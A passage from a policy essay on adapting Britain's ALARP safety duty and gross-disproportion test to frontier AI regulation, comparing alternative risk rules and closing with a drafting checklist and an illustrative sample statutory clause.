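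HSE admits that its upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite", because it derived them from the activities that are hardest to control and most British industries do much better. It similarly based its limit for accidents that kill 50 people on a study of the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. Limits that start from what an industry already does are likely to be weak, so most of the reduction in risk has to come from the duty to keep lowering it below the limit. Other countries' numbers offer little guidance because they vary so widely. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

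### The gross-disproportion test applied to AI

To apply the test, a company estimates the money value of the harm that a measure would avert and multiplies it by a disproportion factor. If the measure costs less than the product, the company has to adopt it. HSE has no formula for the factor, but some of its divisions use rules of thumb that go back to the 1987 Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

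HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* uses the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is one in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk is worth £9,283 at HSE's 2003 values, so if that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

The sums are much larger for AI. Suppose a developer has a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill a million people, or 100 expected deaths a year. A measure that halves the chance averts 50 of them. At $10 million a death, the value used earlier, the benefit is $500 million a year. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to adopt the measure unless it cost more than $5 billion a year.

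In the one-firm model, this developer stops reducing its risk at the limit. Under a plain comparison of costs with benefits to the public, it would have to halve its risk four times, to about one in 160,000, at about $35 million a year for each halving. With a factor of 10, it would have to halve its risk eight times, to about one in 2.6 million, and spend $277 million a year more than it does at the limit. The prices are invented, but the private and public calculations would differ widely under almost any assumptions.

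The test also works better than a fixed limit when risk estimates are wrong. A developer would still have to adopt a measure that costs $200 million a year and halves a true risk of one in 10,000, even if its risk estimate were 20 times too low. The burden of proof helps too. If nobody knows how much a measure would reduce the risk, that counts against the company under the British test, whereas under the US backfit rule the regulator has to show a substantial gain in safety.

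A developer can still underestimate the risk, and a lower estimate reduces the number of measures it must take. The regulator therefore needs its own risk estimate or an assessor that the developer does not choose.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, so no cost would be disproportionate. They think ALARP eases the problem because a developer may proceed once further measures would be grossly disproportionate. But that works only if somebody assigns a finite value to the loss. At $10 million each, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at 10 times the benefit, a developer would have to spend up to $800 million a year to remove a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of human extinction.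 A drafter who finds that excessive could set a floor, as HSE does for individual risk at one in a million a year. The floor would become a new stopping point, but it would be a hundred times lower than a limit of one in 10,000.

The other difficulty is the cost of delay. Suppose a safety measure would postpone a release by three months, and the model would earn $4 billion in that time. HSE counts only costs that a company cannot recover. If the developer merely earns the same money three months later, the cost is the interest, about $50 million at 5 percent a year. If competitors take the customers in the meantime, the cost could approach $4 billion. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, worth $1 billion after applying the factor, would be required at the first cost but not at the second. Developers will say that the revenue is lost, and in a fast-moving market they may be right. A regulator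 can weaken this argument by requiring the measure of every developer, though it cannot require it of developers abroad.

### Objections to ALARP

Critics say that the duty is too vague to obey. Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable" in the 1974 act, according to *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* in SHP, a magazine for safety professionals. HSE concedes in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* that its guidelines require gross disproportion without defining "gross". Frazin (2026) reports in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power* that supporters of the NRC's plan to abolish ALARA make the same complaint.

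HSE responds that companies seldom need to do the calculation. A company that follows a good practice HSE has recognized has usually done enough, and HSE can compare what the company does with that practice. This response is weak for frontier AI, which has little settled practice to copy. A drafter can do better by writing the factor and the value of a death into the law. Disputes would then mainly be about the size of the risk and the cost of the measure.

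The more serious complaint is that the duty makes companies and regulators too cautious, which delays useful technology. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent group commissioned by the prime minister, wrote in an interim report that the prevailing interpretation of "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), recommended that the government, instead of individual regulators, define what risk is tolerable. In a law firm's commentary, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects the change to matter well beyond the nuclear industry.

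The duty has some protection against excessive demands. A company can count permanently lost productivity as a cost of a safety measure, and HSE accepts that it cannot reject a design if the business could not achieve its essential purpose any other way. But a company may count only its own costs. If delaying an AI model would also delay a new medicine, the company could not count the loss to patients, although HSE can consider wider effects when it writes regulations. An AI law could require the regulator to weigh such losses openly, but that would risk giving developers an argument against almost any safeguard.

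Britain has not settled how to define tolerable nuclear risk. In March 2026 the UK government promised to complete the taskforce's reforms by the end of 2027 (*Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*). Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports a think tank's finding that only 10 of 47 recommendations had made significant progress by the autumn, and that clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late. The nuclear regulator is also revising the principles its inspectors use and expects to publish the final version in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026). If the government defines a tolerable risk and directs regulators not to ask for reductions below it, Britain will have created the ceiling on safety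 effort that ALARP was supposed to prevent.

Feakins and colleagues have made the fullest proposal to bring this tradition to AI. They criticize developers' safety cases for concentrating on release. In other hazardous industries, engineers build the case from the start of design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Under the proposal, a developer would record each hazard, the steps taken to remove or reduce it, and the remaining, or residual, risk. A named "risk owner" would then either accept that risk or commit more resources.

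### Other ways to keep pressure below the limit

A government may not want an open-ended duty, or may want to reinforce one. The table compares how ALARP and five other rules fare against the three versions of the ceiling argument.

| Rule | Firms stop at the line | Firms drift up to it | The regulator loses its grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP duty | Answers it | Answers it | Answers it |
| No deterioration | No help | Answers it | Blocks relaxations only |
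| Scheduled tightening | Helps at each step | Little help until the line gets close | Answers it for steps already in law |
| Matching the best current practice | Helps while somebody keeps improving | Helps if others keep their safeguards | Answers it |
| Published risk figures | Weak help | Exposes it | Supplies evidence |
| Charge or premium that rises with risk | Answers it if high enough | Answers it if high enough | Little help |

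A no-deterioration rule stops a developer whose risk is well below the limit from letting it rise towards the limit, as US law does for clean air. HSE also tries to ensure that its decisions improve standards or at least maintain them. If the rule forbade any rise above the lowest risk a developer has reported, measurement error would tighten the baseline by accident. With the error assumed in the one-firm example, the lowest of four estimates of an unchanged risk is typically a little over a third of the true figure. The rule would also penalize careful developers. A developer at 0.001 percent could not exceed that level, while a competitor at 0.009 percent could stay where it was, so a company that expected the rule might let its risk rise before the baseline year.

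Applying the rule to safeguards avoids most of this. A developer could not remove or weaken a safeguard until an assessor had compared the risk before and after the change, using the same method, and found that the risk would not rise. HSE likewise lets companies relax their controls when circumstances change, provided the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. The rule would also have to cover new models, since a new model can raise the risk even if every safeguard stays in place.

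Under scheduled tightening, the law sets out future reductions in the limit from the start. A constant limit of 0.1 percent a year permits a total risk of about 1 percent over ten years, while a limit that starts at 0.1 percent and halves every year permits about 0.2 percent. The regulator does not have to justify each reduction separately, and a developer that does well on safety this year does not trigger a stricter limit. Companies may also act before a reduction takes effect, as Gray suggested factories do.

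The schedule could become impossible to meet. If the unmitigated risk doubled every six months, a developer at a limit that halved every year would have to make its safeguards eight times as effective each year. Legislators would be pressed to grant exemptions, and some companies might give up, as the worst chicken plants may have done when their standard tightened. The law can make each reduction automatic unless the legislature votes to stop it, so that those who want to allow more risk have to make their case in public.

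A duty to match the best current practice becomes stricter as the industry improves. In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, Holmes, an HSE official writing in a personal capacity, describes a "technology-based" test that requires companies to use state-of-the-art protection whatever the circumstances. He objects that this can be absurd, since a furniture maker would not need the dust controls of a computer-chip factory. HSE instead asks what is good practice for the activity in question and keeps the answer under review, because new technology can make a higher standard practicable. It also warns that a method may fall short even if the whole industry uses it.

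The EU Code's "state of the art" wording comes close to such a duty, but developers could still argue that no further safeguard is necessary. A drafter could close that gap by requiring each developer to adopt any safeguard that another developer has shown to work on a comparable model, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The regulator would need the power to obtain details of every company's safeguards, since a developer that invents a better one may want to keep it secret. If all the leading companies stopped improving their safeguards at the same time, the duty would not require them to do more.

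Publishing residual-risk figures would allow the kind of comparison that put pressure on carmakers and chicken plants, although staff, insurers, journalists and legislators are more likely to use the figures than customers are. To be comparable, the figures would have to come from assessors using a common method and include the mean, the range and any change since the last report. Otherwise developers would compete to produce the lowest estimate. The regulator could withhold details that would help an attacker. Publishing the name of the risk owner would give one executive a personal reason to ask for another safety measure.

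A charge that rises with risk rewards every reduction, as in the one-firm model, but it has to be very large to have much effect. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and the developer paid the full expected harm, a risk of 0.01 percent would cost it $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save $500 million, far more than the reduction would cost, and the developer would keep reducing the risk until it reached about 0.0005 percent.

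Insurance would have much less effect, because no insurer could pay for such a loss. If a developer had to buy $10 billion of cover, the fair premium at an annual risk of 0.01 percent would be $1 million a year, and halving the risk would save only $500,000 a year. A smaller discount tied directly to a specific safeguard might still matter in a close case, since HSE lets a company subtract such a discount from the safeguard's cost in the ALARP calculation. Insurers could also require safeguards and inspections as a condition of cover.

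A charge also gives developers a financial reason to seek low risk estimates. The developer paying $1 billion could save $900 million by persuading the assessor to lower its estimate tenfold. The developer might also treat the payment as permission to take the risk, so a charge should supplement a limit instead of replacing it.

Any of these rules could still fail if approval weakened liability, as it did for medical devices. A tolerance therefore needs a sentence that preserves the right to sue and the regulator's power to order further measures.

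### Checklist and sample clause

A drafter can check a proposed tolerance against these points:

1. The limit fixes a total for the whole industry and gives each developer a yearly share.
2. It covers training and internal use as well as release, and harm that occurs in later years.
3. It defines the severity of harm and, if it counts only added risk, fixes the baseline in a named year.
4. Developers below the limit still have a duty to reduce risk, and they have to prove that a measure costs too much.
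5. The law states the disproportion factor, the value of a death and the treatment of delay.
6. Nobody can weaken a safeguard without a like-for-like estimate from an independent assessor.
7. The limit tightens on a fixed schedule, and somebody must review it after a serious incident.
8. The public can see each developer's estimate, its range and any change of method.
9. Meeting the limit is no defense in court and does not restrict the regulator.

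The clause below puts these points into legal form. Its figures are illustrative.

> (1) In any year, the probability that the activities of all frontier developers cause an event that kills one million people or more must not exceed one in 10,000. The regulator must divide this total among developers and keep one-tenth of it for new ones. "Activities" include training, internal use and release. Harm counts towards the year of the activity that caused it, and the estimate must exclude risk that other technology would have posed anyway, unless the activity increases it. (2) A developer within its share must still adopt every measure that would reduce this probability, unless it proves that the measure would cost more than ten times its benefit, valued at $10 million for each expected death averted. The cost of a delay includes only revenue that the developer cannot recover later. The developer's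 ability to pay is irrelevant. (3) A developer must not remove or weaken a safeguard unless an assessor appointed by the regulator, using the same method for both versions, finds that the probability will not rise. (4) The total in subsection (1) halves every two years unless the legislature votes to keep it. The regulator must also review the total within 90 days of a serious incident, and may lower it. (5) Every six months, each developer must publish the assessor's mean estimate of its risk, the range of estimates, any change of method, and the name of the executive who accepted the remaining risk. (6) Compliance with subsection (1) does not show that a risk is acceptable or that a developer took reasonable care. It does not limit anyone's liability or the regulator's power to order further measures.
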